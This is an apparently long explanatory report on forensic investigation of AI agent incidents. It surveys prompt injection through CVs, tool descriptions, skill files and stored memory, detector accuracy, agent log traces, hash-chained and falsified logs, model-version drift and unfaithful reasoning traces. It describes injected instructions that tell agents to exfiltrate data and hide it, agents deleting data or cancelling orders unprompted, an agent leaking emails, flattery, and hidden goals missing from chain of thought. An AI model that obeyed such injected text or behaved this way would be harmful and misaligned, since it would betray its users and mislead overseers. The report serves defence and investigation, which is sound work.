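Shared documents work in much the same way. In David C's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and a recruiter's model reads it while scoring candidates. Once an employee saves that CV to a shared drive, it may appear to come from inside the company. Scanning for such instructions is difficult because many workplace documents contain legitimate ones. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that its defences wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved texts, most of which contained instruction-like language, as technical manuals do.

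### Tool descriptions

An agent learns what a tool does from a written description, which the harness places in the context window. *MCPTox* (2025) calls malicious instructions in that description "tool poisoning". These instructions reach the model before any tool runs, so monitoring the tool's activity may catch the attack too late.

There is little evidence of how common these attacks are. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) identified six among the suspicious descriptions it detected in one large registry. One told the model to call an additional tool after finishing the user's task. The study also used fixed rules to look for ordinary vulnerabilities in the servers' code, and flagged 377 servers. The researchers inspected 41 of these by hand and found only four false alarms, so fixed rules can be precise when the fault is in the code.

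Measuring what scanners miss requires tools already known to be malicious. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes 120 purpose-built malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. One open-source scanner flagged only four, all with poisoned descriptions. That scanner concentrates on descriptions, and many of the servers attacked in other ways. The scanner in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) flagged 367 of 491 poisoned samples (74.7%), but it looks for signs of powerful capabilities, which legitimate tools can also have.

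A tool's description can also change after someone has approved it. The scanner in *Exposed by Design* requests the list of tools twice, sometimes 30 seconds apart, and compares the responses. This can catch a change made between the two requests, but not one made a month later.

### Skill files

A skill is an add-on made up of a plain-language instruction file and, sometimes, scripts. The agent loads the instructions when they seem relevant to its task. Marketplaces offer tens of thousands of skills, which has allowed researchers to study them on a large scale.

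Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, did the most to establish which skills were really malicious. They collected 98,380 skills from two registries and searched them with fixed patterns and a language model, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment with fake login details and recorded what it did. Two researchers then separately reviewed the 762 that showed a warning sign and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 3.7% of the 4,287 candidates.

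The registries removed all 157. The researchers treat this as independent confirmation, although the maintainers had received their evidence. The true total is probably higher, because each test run lasted at most 60 seconds, and 93.2% of a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates contained triggers that had not fired in that time.

Of the 632 flaws in the confirmed skills, 84.2% were in the instruction files and 8.5% in executable code. The flaws in the instruction files included commands as well as prose. The most common flaw was a command to download and run outside code, which a conventional scanner could recognise if it were run on the instruction file. Flaws that worked by steering the agent made up 33.1%. One email skill, for example, told the agent to copy every message to an outsider and keep quiet about it. One publisher produced 54.1% of the malicious skills, so the percentages partly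 reflect that publisher's habits.

Other counts differ, partly because they measure different things. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) found high-severity problems in 5.2% of 31,132 skills, but a risky pattern may be a careless mistake rather than a deliberate attack. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned 134,934 skills and identified 82 that hid a malicious purpose. It counted security-testing tools separately because they are designed for offensive use but don't attack their user.

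Scanners disagree about which skills to flag. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared scanners on two marketplaces and found that they flagged from 3.8% to 41.9% of skills. Of the 27,111 skills that five scanners had all examined, at least one scanner flagged 8,402, but all five flagged only 33.

Holzbauer and colleagues then used a language model to compare 2,887 flagged cases with the software projects around them. A command that looks alarming alone may make sense in a project for managing servers. Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, belonged to a suspicious project. Two people checked 18 of the projects and judged all of them benign, but that could easily happen even if one project in ten were malicious. An attacker could also build a respectable-looking project around a harmful skill.

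Koc and colleagues' results suggest that scanners disagree because they examine different things. VirusTotal mostly checks files for known malware, while SkillSpector examines a skill's instructions and the powers it requests. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the 206 skills that the marketplace judged malicious, and SkillSpector flagged 6.8%. Among the 25,504 skills judged only suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%. These figures measure disagreement, not accuracy, because a language model produced the marketplace's verdicts. Several of the researchers work for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector.

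### Stored memory

Some agents save notes from one session and load them in later ones. Ewing (2026), in *How Do You Know When an AI Agent Has Gone Rogue?*, argues that an injected instruction can enter these notes and influence the agent long after the original email or page has gone. His article is an opinion piece without measurements, but the mechanism follows from how such agents work. Because the harm can occur in a later session than the attack, an investigator who reads only the final session may find a note that appears to be the agent's own, with no sign that a stranger supplied its contents.

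### Can language models detect the attacks?

A detector that uses a language model can respond to meaning as well as exact phrases. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 small detectors and two general-purpose models acting as judges. Liu obtained text that was certainly harmless by replaying the correct tool calls from two sets of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without running a model. Liu then inserted published attacks and labelled every output that changed.

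The results depended heavily on the test. With the false-alarm rate held at 1%, a detector called PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks in BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and coding answers, but only 2.1% in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA. The best detector, which Horizon-Labs trained on text resembling what agents read, caught 82.2% of attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench. The two judges caught between 54% and 78% in the agent tests.

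At their normal settings, the detectors had false-alarm rates ranging from zero to over 90%. PIGuard classified a routine message confirming a password change as an attack with full confidence. Another detector flagged 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo outputs, which was enough to interrupt 69.1% of tasks because a single alarm can stop a multi-step task. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) criticises the common practice of reporting one combined score, which can hide a high false-alarm rate. In *SkillMutator* (2026), even a scanner trained specifically on skills raised eight unsupported alarms on 100 clean skills.

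Running several detectors together does not solve the problem. In *WAInjectBench* (Liu et al., 2025), the detectors flagged different harmless texts, so their combined false-alarm rate was nearly the sum of the individual rates. The attacks were also all fixed in advance. An attacker who adapted to a particular detector would probably evade it more often, so Liu et al. treat the catch rates as upper limits.

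### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a company scans 100,000 documents, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious documents and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It therefore raises 95 true alerts and 99,900 × 0.02 = 1,998 false ones. The share of alerts that are real is

95 / (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%.

Staff would have to read about 22 flagged documents to find one attack. Harmless documents are so much more common than attacks that most flags are false alarms, even though the detector catches nearly every attack and rarely flags a harmless document.

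For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. To show that it is this good, a detector would have to process roughly 3,000 harmless texts without a single false alarm, and Liu's larger agent test included only 1,533 harmless texts. The Horizon-Labs detector wrongly flagged 0.7% of them. At that rate, only about one alert in eight would be real, even if the detector caught all 100 malicious documents.

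The odds improve after an incident, because an investigator can focus on what the agent read before the harmful action. If there were 50 documents and exactly one was malicious, the same 95% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate would produce on average 0.95 true alerts and 0.98 false ones, so about half the alerts would be real. But this assumes there was an injection, which is often what the investigator is trying to find out.

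### Mistaking an injection for an error, and the reverse

An injected action can look like a model error. EchoLeak's email told Copilot not to mention it, and the employee would have seen only an apparently broken image. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's research agent. The agent contacted the attacker's site from the provider's servers, so the victim's browser and company monitoring might have had no record of the request. An investigator with only those records could conclude that the model had leaked data unprompted, or could miss the leak.

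Investigators can just as easily make the opposite mistake and blame an attack that did not cause the failure. A company whose agent has made a costly error may prefer to blame an outsider, and an agent that reads thousands of pages may well have read some hostile text. Finding that text does not prove that it caused the error. In Khodayari and colleagues' trials, models ignored the injected instruction at least 92% of the time. Tracing an action to a particular passage takes further tests, which can't be run without the passage.

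The instructions an agent followed may no longer be available at their original source. Holzbauer and colleagues found that 21,800 skills listed by marketplaces had disappeared from the projects that were supposed to contain them. Another 121 skills pointed to abandoned projects whose names a stranger could take over, so the same link might later lead to different instructions. David C advises organisations to consider logging the model's full input and output, along with its tool use.

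A log entry recording that the agent opened the supplier's note is not enough for the bicycle shop to show why the table was deleted. If the supplier has since replaced the note and the shop kept no copy, the shop can blame the note and the supplier can blame the model, because the deleted table is consistent with both explanations.

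## What records does an agent leave, and how are its actions rebuilt from them?

An agent that runs on its owner's computer can leave a detailed history there, even if nobody planned for an investigation. Jan Gruber and Jan-Niclas Hilgert mapped that history for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*. The owner installs OpenClaw on a computer or rented server and sends it requests through messaging apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. It can run commands, change files, control a web browser and send email. It can also hand part of a task to a subagent, a temporary helper that works under the main agent's authority.

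### Finding the traces

Gruber and Hilgert first read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it might store data. Then, on a virtual machine (a simulated computer), they carried out one action at a time, such as installing the agent, sending it a voice message, adding a calendar event or starting a subagent. After each action they saved a disk image, an exact copy of the disk.

A program compared each image with the one before it and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared, or changed its name, contents or timestamps. The researchers filtered out the changes that the operating system makes anyway, then opened the remaining files and compared their contents with what they had typed.

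An investigator at a real incident has no "before" image, but can use the resulting catalogue to find and interpret each kind of trace. The catalogue covers only one version of OpenClaw on Debian Linux, and leaves out main memory and network traffic. OpenClaw's code was changing quickly during the study, so some file locations may already be out of date.

### What the agent was and could do

OpenClaw keeps nearly all its data in one hidden folder in the user's home directory. The main settings file lists the model, messaging channels and permissions, but it shows only the current settings, and an investigator needs those from the time of the harm. OpenClaw keeps older copies of the file as backups, each with the date of its last change. The latest backup from before the incident approximates the settings then in force, and comparing successive backups shows what changed. If a permission became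 broader the day before a deletion, the investigator has reason to suspect misconfiguration.

The list of available tools is harder to recover because OpenClaw does not explicitly log it. Gruber and Hilgert found copies in the program's runtime logs, which record technical events. Those entries had nothing linking them to a particular conversation, so an investigator would have to match them to conversations by time.

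### What it knew

OpenClaw keeps its memory mainly in plain text files. The files are daily notes, a user profile with details such as the owner's time zone and current projects, and a long-term memory file that the harness inserts into the standing instructions. Those instructions tell the agent to read the two most recent daily notes at the start of a session.

OpenClaw does not store the context window, which an investigator needs to compare the agent with a competent one. The investigator can recover part of it from the session transcript, which keeps the content involved whenever the agent reads or edits a file with a tool. This content also lets the investigator rebuild earlier versions of the memory files. For example, if a hostile email led the agent to save a note three weeks ago, that session's transcript may still contain the edit. The transcript does not record edits the owner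 made by hand in a text editor.

In long sessions, the transcript marks each point where the harness compressed earlier text, so an investigator can see when the agent may have lost an instruction.

### Who spoke to it

The transcript also contains the conversation. A message from Telegram includes the sender's display name, username and account number, along with the time. OpenClaw keeps the files users send in a separate folder.

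The transcript can mislead a reader because the owner may not have seen all of it. With some models, OpenClaw sends the owner only the text marked as the final answer and holds back the reasoning and tool details. A line in which the model plans a deletion therefore doesn't prove that the owner knew about the plan.

When the main agent delegates a task, OpenClaw stores the task description in the subagent's transcript with the role "user", as if a person had written it. To see where the request came from, the investigator has to find the tool call in the main transcript that started the subagent.

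### What it did

OpenClaw records each action as two entries, a tool call and a result. The tool call contains the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier. The result repeats the identifier and adds the output, a timestamp and an error flag. For a shell command, it may also include the duration and the exit code, a number that shows whether the command succeeded. Scheduled jobs have their own logs, with times and outcomes, so an investigator can identify activity that did not immediately follow a user message.

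The runtime logs separately record the start and end of tool calls, with the same identifiers as the transcript. A call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript suggests that someone has tampered with the transcript. When OpenClaw starts, it deletes log files older than 24 hours, so an owner who restarts an agent two days after it misbehaves may delete the log needed to explain what happened.

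When a conversation is deleted, OpenClaw removes it from its index and adds the deletion time to the transcript's file name, but leaves the transcript on the disk.

### What prompted each action

Once the actions are in order, the investigator can trace each one to its origin. Gruber and Hilgert sort the actions into four classes: directly instructed by the user, inferred from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, and indeterminate.

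Reasoning traces can help here, but OpenClaw can store only what the model's provider sends. Providers such as Anthropic and Google return summaries of the reasoning and an encrypted version that the investigator cannot read. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but they also cite studies in which models often failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers.

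In this invented example, the bicycle shop's owner uses an assistant that keeps records as OpenClaw does, and it leaves these entries on a Tuesday.

| Time | Where the entry is | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:10 | Main transcript | Message from the owner's Telegram account: "Accept the Leeds quote by email and tidy the orders folder" |
| 10:02:31 | Main transcript | Call 41: email the Leeds supplier to accept the quote. Result 41: sent |
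| 10:02:58 | Main transcript | Call 42: delete 14 files from the orders folder. Result 42: exit code 0 (success) |
| 10:03:20 | Main transcript | Call 43: start a subagent with the task "Cancel duplicate orders". Result 43: started |
| 10:03:21 | Subagent transcript | Message with the role "user": "Cancel duplicate orders" |
| 10:03:49 | Subagent transcript | Call 7: email a York supplier to cancel order 118. Result 7: sent |
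| 14:30:05 | Runtime log only | Call 58: write to the price list. Ended without error |

The owner asked for the email to Leeds, so that action is *instructed*.

The deletion is *inferred*, because "tidy" might mean deleting old files or sorting them into subfolders. If the memory files showed that the owner had once told the agent that "tidy" means deleting anything more than a year old, and the 14 files were that old, the deletion would count as instructed too.

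Call 43 shows that the main agent wrote the cancellation request. The subagent's transcript labels the request "user", so anyone who read only that transcript would take the cancellation for an instructed action. Cancelling a supplier order goes well beyond tidying a folder. If no memory file or scheduled job mentions duplicate orders either, the cancellation is *self-initiated*.

The change to the price list is *indeterminate*. The runtime log shows that the agent made it, but the transcript has no call 58 and no message that might have led to it. Somebody may have removed those lines, or the program may have failed to save them. If the owner restarts the assistant on Thursday, Tuesday's log will be erased too. The only remaining evidence will be the altered price list, which anyone with access to the folder could have changed.

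None of these classes clearly fits an action requested by a third party. Suppose the main agent had read an email from a rival shop asking it to cancel order 118. The owner did not instruct the agent to cancel the order, and calling the cancellation self-initiated would hide the attack. An investigator who suspects prompt injection should add a fifth class for actions requested in outside text.

### Five classes of evidence

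Gruber and Hilgert group the traces into five classes, which they call planes, and suggest them as a checklist for other agents. They compared the classes with published lists of the traces left by AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building groups of cooperating agents (Walker et al., 2024), and by the ChatGPT mobile app (Dragonas et al., 2024).

| Class of evidence | OpenClaw | AutoGen | ChatGPT app |
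|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Reasoning traces, changes of model | None recovered | None on the phone |
| Identity and configuration | Settings, backups, persona files, credentials | Agent definitions and model settings in the program's code | App preferences, account details, custom instructions |
| Knowledge | Memory files, user profile, search index | Conversation context in main memory only | Stored conversations |
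| Communication | Messages from each channel, received files | Encrypted network traffic | Messages, voice recordings, uploaded files |
| Actions | Paired tool calls and results, job logs | No structured records recovered | Almost none |

The ChatGPT app has little in the reasoning and action rows because, as tested, it was a chat program that did not act on the phone. AutoGen does run agents, so its gaps need another explanation. According to Gruber and Hilgert, Walker and colleagues used traditional disk, memory and network methods and did not treat reasoning traces or structured action records as evidence to look for. AutoGen had also stopped supporting its runtime logging. An empty row in an investigator's report can therefore mean either that the agent left no records of that type or that the investigator did not look for them.

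Every trace in the two published lists fitted one of the five classes, which Gruber and Hilgert count in favour of the scheme. But this is a weak test of the scheme for agents, because the lists contained almost no reasoning or action traces for either comparison system.

### Why the same request can leave different traces

Forensic examiners often test a theory by repeating the suspected action on a clean machine and checking whether it leaves the same traces. This does not always work with OpenClaw. When Gruber and Hilgert asked the agent for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes added a line to a file of periodic tasks. Its behavior still varied when they held constant everything they could control.

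An agent's actions can vary for three reasons: the model's output is partly random, the harness rebuilds the context window from files that keep changing, and outside services may reply differently from one moment to the next.

Settings files, stored credentials and folder layout stayed the same across runs, while reasoning traces, the sequence of tool calls and the agent's notes to itself differed. Gruber and Hilgert give examples but no rates, so an investigator cannot tell from their work how often to expect a difference.

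An agent may handle the same request differently each time, so an investigator can conclude less from a missing trace. If the owner claims to have asked for a reminder and the disk holds no scheduled job, the owner may still be telling the truth, because the agent may have recorded the reminder in a different file. Likewise, a rerun that produces different tool calls does not show that the original transcript is false. A missing settings file is more suspicious, because ordinary software writes it the same way every time.

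### Logging that someone has to switch on

OpenClaw stores a lot by default. With many other agents, the operator has to decide what to log before anything goes wrong.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data, has drafted a format for agents. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that replied. Shared field names make it easier to match records from different products. The format is still unsettled. Greptime (2026), a database company, noted in May that it remained in "Development" status.

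The most useful fields are "opt-in", so a log can follow the convention and contain none of them. These fields are the messages sent to the model, its replies, the standing instructions and the tool descriptions. There are sensible reasons to make them optional, since messages often include personal data and tool descriptions can be very long. But an investigator needs these records to look for injected text.

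In an example from OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples*, a user asks about the weather in Paris. The entry for the tool call gives the tool's name, "get_weather", and an identifier, but "Paris" appears only in the recorded messages. If the bicycle shop's log followed that example without the optional messages, it would show that the agent had used its deletion tool but not which table it had deleted.

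### Sealing a log against later changes

An operator who has logged everything may still have to convince others that nobody edited the log afterwards. The usual technique is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data, and any change to the data changes the fingerprint. In the system that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, each row of the log includes the hash of the row before it. If *r*ᵢ is the content of row *i*, its hash is

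*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, *r*ᵢ),

where SHA-256 is a standard method for computing hashes. Suppose that a log has 100 rows and someone changes "delete" to "read" in row 50. The stored hash of row 50 no longer matches its content. Correcting that hash breaks the link to row 51, correcting row 51 breaks row 52, and so on to the end.

A person who controls the whole log can recompute every row. To guard against this, the operator has to store a copy of the latest hash where that person can't change it. If the bicycle shop sends *h*₁₀₀ to its accountant on Friday and somebody rewrites the log on Saturday, the hash at row 100 will no longer match the accountant's copy.

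In *aiAuthZ*, the operator can erase private text from a sealed log and still show that the rest of the log is intact, because the chain covers a fingerprint of each message, not the message itself.

A hash chain protects only what somebody put into the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents another sealed log for agents, states that it does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the records of aider, a coding agent, and then made its harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence that the model had never produced. The chain verified as intact in all 28 runs.

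Records can also be incomplete without anyone trying to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Such gaps, and others caused by calls with invalid arguments, affected 19 of 28 runs with one model, but the transcripts looked complete. Human readers missed most altered records. By majority vote, they flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones.

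Dai and colleagues recommend keeping a second record that the harness does not write. Their second record logged what passed between the harness and the model, and which programs the harness ran. Comparing the two records on one set of runs exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean records. Few operators are likely to have a similar second record. The researchers had a language model audit the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found that only the harness wrote the record in all of them. A model from another company also found no exceptions.

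For many actions, a suitable second record already exists. A mail server logs the messages it delivers, and a database logs the commands it runs. In an invented case from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a firm says that a person approved every email with an attachment that its agent sent outside the firm. The agent's log is sealed and verifies correctly, but it lists three such emails, while the mail server's log lists four from the same account.

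The fourth email proves that the agent's log does not cover everything sent from the account, but either the agent or a member of staff may have sent it. Zhao classes the question of who did as undecidable until another record identifies the sender.

### A separate identity for each agent

That doubt would not arise if the agent had its own account. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) describe how agents could have their own identities under existing security standards. They submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, and one of its working groups adopted it in September 2026. According to API Evangelist's summary, each agent must have exactly one identifier, which stays the same for as long as that identity exists.

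When an agent works for several people, its name alone doesn't show whom it was acting for. An early draft of the proposal (IETF, 2026) therefore requires audit trails to record the user as well as the agent. With both names in the log, an investigator could tell whether a clerk deleted something or the agent deleted it on the clerk's behalf.

Large platforms may start and retire many agents for one customer, and reusing a name would make an old agent's actions look like a new one's. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a related draft by an Anthropic employee, would give each agent an identifier that the platform can never reassign.

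All of these texts are drafts, and following them is voluntary. Zhao also finds a gap in the version that the working group adopted. That version requires tamper-evident audit records and lists seven fields they must contain. The fields include the action the agent requested, but not details such as the recipient of an email. An operator could meet these requirements and be able to prove that its agent had sent an email, but not to whom.

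## Why can two investigators reach different conclusions about the same incident?

Two careful investigators can disagree because they have different evidence. A firm that runs an agent has the agent's settings and perhaps its transcripts, the company that supplies the model has the model, and a regulator may start with only a few customers' complaints. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that investigators should therefore establish what they can access before deciding how to proceed.

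### Three levels of access

An investigator with full or "white-box" access has the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), training data and training settings. This is typically a developer examining its own model. An investigator with "grey-box" access has the records of the deployment, such as logs, standing instructions, tool calls and the documents the agent could search, but not the weights or training data. Companies that rent a model usually have this level of access. An investigator with "black-box" access sees only the system's inputs and outputs and their timing, and needs the provider's help to learn more.

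Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the difference with an invented case. A financial advice firm runs an agent on another company's model. The agent can search a document store, read customers' histories and make transactions that pass policy checks. Over several weeks it steers customers towards a fraudulent product, and eventually makes a transaction nobody authorised. Someone may have poisoned the examples used to fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular use) or planted a false document in the store. The cause could also be a prompt injection, a model update or weak controls on the transaction tool.

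The provider has full access. It compares the steering with its training data, using methods that estimate which examples contributed to a behaviour, and traces the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples. The paper rates this finding as high confidence.

The firm has only its deployment records. It freezes a copy of the document store and matches the agent's tool calls to the logs. The suspect document alone does not reproduce the steering, and the policy checks ran as configured. These findings make two explanations less likely, but the firm cannot examine the training data, so it assigns its account medium confidence.

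The regulator has transcripts and the name of a model version. It builds a surrogate, which imitates the original model, and shows that the harmful advice was systematic, but it cannot tell whether the cause was in the model or in the text the model received. By then the provider has also updated the model, so the regulator has low confidence in its conclusion.

These ratings illustrate an argument and do not measure anyone's accuracy. The paper states that nobody has yet evaluated its workflow on a collection of real investigations. It also warns that the provider's methods are often approximate and hard for outsiders to reproduce, so "high" may be generous. The provider's finding is more believable here because the provider blamed its own training data. If it had blamed the firm's document store, the firm would have had good reason to ask for an independent check.

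The provider's access also has limits, because the model's weights contain no evidence about how well the firm configured its policy checks. In the example, the checks ran as configured but let an unauthorised transaction through, which suggests that the firm had configured them badly. The firm's final report combines its own findings with the provider's and rates each claim separately.

Investigators with different access may even assign the same incident to different categories of cause. The regulator could classify the steering as a model error, while the provider, who can see that someone tampered with the training examples, classifies it as an attack.

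### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers collect short-lived evidence first, because a computer's memory may be gone in minutes while its disk lasts for years. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems, starting with the evidence that decays fastest.

| Order | Evidence | Can an investigator recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory of the AI chips, including the model's intermediate calculations | Rarely, and usually only if someone set up the capture beforehand |
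| 2 | The context window | Only if someone logged or intercepted it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Only if someone was recording the traffic |
| 4 | Main memory of the computers running the agent | In principle, but few tools can interpret it |
| 5 | Server and model logs | Usually, if logging was on |
| 6 | The document store | Yes, but its contents keep changing |
| 7 | Saved tool calls and the agent's memory | Yes, if the harness records them |
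| 8 | The model's weights | Easily, for whoever holds them |
| 9 | Training data and the history of the model's development | Yes, but they usually stay with the developer |

The evidence at the top of the table has often disappeared by the time the injured party starts to investigate. The evidence at the bottom is stable and may explain the most, but it usually belongs to the provider. There is no standard procedure for disclosing it, so the injured party depends on the provider's cooperation.

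This applies best to causes inside the model, such as poisoned training data. When the cause is a prompt injection, as with the note to the bicycle shop, the most useful record is the context window, which the shop itself could have saved. The model's weights would not reveal who altered the note.

### When the model has changed

An investigator who has saved the inputs can run them again, but the provider may have changed the model in the meantime without changing its name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that GPT-4o kept the same label throughout an episode in April 2025, when an update made it flatter its users and OpenAI reversed the change within four days. If a company's agent misbehaved that week and the company reran the task a week later, it would have tested a different model.

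Ristea and Mavroudis also examined the best identifier OpenAI offered, a "fingerprint" attached to each reply to identify the configuration that produced it. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 they repeatedly sent the same prompt to six model names, kept every setting they controlled constant, and collected 69,600 fingerprints. Four of the names were dated versions, which developers generally treat as fixed, but each of these returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints. No fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of the replies under any name.

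This does not prove that the models' weights changed, because a new fingerprint could also reflect different hardware or server software, and OpenAI does not publish exactly what the fingerprint covers. But an investigator can't use the fingerprint to confirm that a rerun reached the same system. OpenAI has since deprecated it and does not offer it in its newer interface.

The instructions given to a model can also change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt.

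An undisclosed update can make a replay worthless. Suppose the bicycle shop reruns its Friday clean-up 100 times and the agent never deletes the "customers" table. If the model is unchanged and used to make this mistake in 5% of runs, the chance of 100 clean reruns is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%.

After 100 clean reruns, the shop could conclude that the mistake was probably rarer than 5% only if it knew the model hadn't changed. If the provider has since corrected the fault, the reruns should be clean however often the old model made the mistake, and the shop could not tell from the results whether this had happened.

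Outsiders can sometimes detect a model update. Some providers return the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found that these can reveal a single step of fine-tuning. The test in *You've Changed* (2025) needs only the generated text, but it cannot determine whether a model update caused a change in an application's behaviour. Both methods require measurements from before the update, which an injured party may not have. A provider could also deliberately hide a model substitution from tests based on text alone, according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025).

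Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for model-version attestation, a verifiable, time-stamped link between a behaviour and the exact model, configuration and retrieved documents behind it. In the design that Ristea and Mavroudis describe, the provider runs the model in a protected area of the hardware. When the model starts, the hardware generates a commitment to the model's weights and configuration. It then signs each output with a key tied to that commitment, so any change to the system produces a different attestation.

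With attestation, the bicycle shop could compare the signed record of the deletion with the signed records of its 100 reruns. If they matched, the clean reruns would be evidence about the system that made the deletion. If they differed, the shop would know that it had tested a different system, but it could test the original only if the provider had kept a copy of the old model.

Attestation also needs the provider's participation and expensive engineering, and it does not protect against a provider that controls the whole system. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) explores a less demanding approach, in which a trusted auditor uses secret test material to check a model's identity from the reasoning summaries that users can see.

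Even an unchanged model may be hard to replay under controlled conditions. Anthropic's newer models reject requests that change the randomness settings, according to its developer guide *Thinking*. Several, including Claude Opus 5.5, also check whether returned reasoning blocks still follow the conversation that produced them. If an investigator deletes the supplier's note from a saved conversation to test its influence, the later blocks fail this check and the service may refuse the request. The investigator would then have to let the model redo everything after the note, which might change other steps too.

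### What a reasoning trace leaves out

Investigators can rarely get around these problems by reading the reasoning the model generated at the time, because the customer rarely gets more than a summary of it, as OpenClaw's records showed. At Anthropic, a different model writes that summary, and newer models leave it out unless the developer requests it. OpenAI does not return the reasoning text either, but its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that users can receive summaries.

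McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, reports searching a coding agent's session logs for its reasoning and finding a 600-character encrypted signature but no text. A firm that finds the same thing after an incident can't request the missing summaries retroactively. It can ask the provider for help. In 2025, Anthropic's *Extended thinking* directed customers who "in rare cases" needed the full text from Claude 4 models to the company's sales team.

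Some newer Claude models write short progress notes between tool calls for the person watching the agent. When reasoning summaries are turned on, these notes look exactly like the summaries. An investigator who reads "Removing the last temporary tables" may therefore be reading a message to the user rather than a summary of the model's reasoning.

Researchers have also tested whether complete traces include what influenced a model's answer. In a typical test, they ask the model a multiple-choice question, then repeat the question with a hint, such as a line claiming that a Stanford professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the hint appears in its reasoning.

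In *Lie to Me* (2026), how often models appeared to acknowledge hints depended greatly on whether the researchers read the reasoning traces or the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its traces but in none of its answers. Two other models did so in 97.8% of their traces, but in 3.0% and 5.3% of their answers. These figures are approximate because they come from a keyword search. The study also used two automated methods to measure how often the reasoning was faithful overall, which gave 69.7% and 82.6% of cases.

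A model's stated reasoning can also omit influences that nobody planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models sometimes justify an answer without mentioning a systematic bias behind it, even on ordinary questions. Models designed to reason at length did better but still had the problem. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 could pursue a simple hidden goal alongside its main task without leaving any readable sign of it. The model could do this when researchers gave it meaningless filler text, which allowed it to do more computation before answering.

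*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the use of hint tests to measure honesty. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and that a model can mention a hint that didn't influence it. Its experiments used small models of at most 8 billion parameters, so the argument is less certain for the models behind most commercial agents.

On either view, an investigator should not rule out the supplier's note as the cause of the bicycle shop's deletion just because the agent never mentions it in the trace. A trace in which the agent repeats the note's instruction and then plans the deletion is much more useful, because it gives the investigator a specific explanation to test. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.7's reasoning, so it could report that the model had identified its target as real. A customer using the same model with its default settings would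 have had only the tool calls.

### What a confession is worth

After an incident, people often ask the agent to explain its actions, as PocketOS's founder did. The harness adds the question to whatever remains of the conversation in the context window, and the model, which has no stored motive to look up, generates a new reply.

A model asked to explain its actions may no longer have its earlier reasoning. By default, OpenAI's models released before GPT-5.6 do not receive reasoning from earlier turns, and many of Anthropic's older models lose it when the user sends a new message. Newer models can receive it if the harness sends it back. Their explanation is then an interpretation of that reasoning, which may have left out what actually influenced the model. Some newer Claude models may also refuse to reveal their reasoning in an answer.

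The wording of the question matters too. An agent may apologise when accused even if it did nothing wrong, so an apology is poor evidence of fault. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Ash that apologised to two people who accused it of violating privacy. One had a genuine complaint, because Ash had published the names of six researchers without their consent. The other was a researcher who was trying to obtain other people's emails and made the accusation to shift the blame. Ash later gave him a list of 124 emails.

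An agent's confession can still provide leads. If it mentions an access token in a particular file, the investigator can check whether the file exists and whether the transcript shows the agent opening it. The investigator can also give the transcript to a model that wasn't involved and ask it the same question the agent was asked. If that model gives a similar explanation, the agent's confession probably provides no information beyond what is in the transcript.

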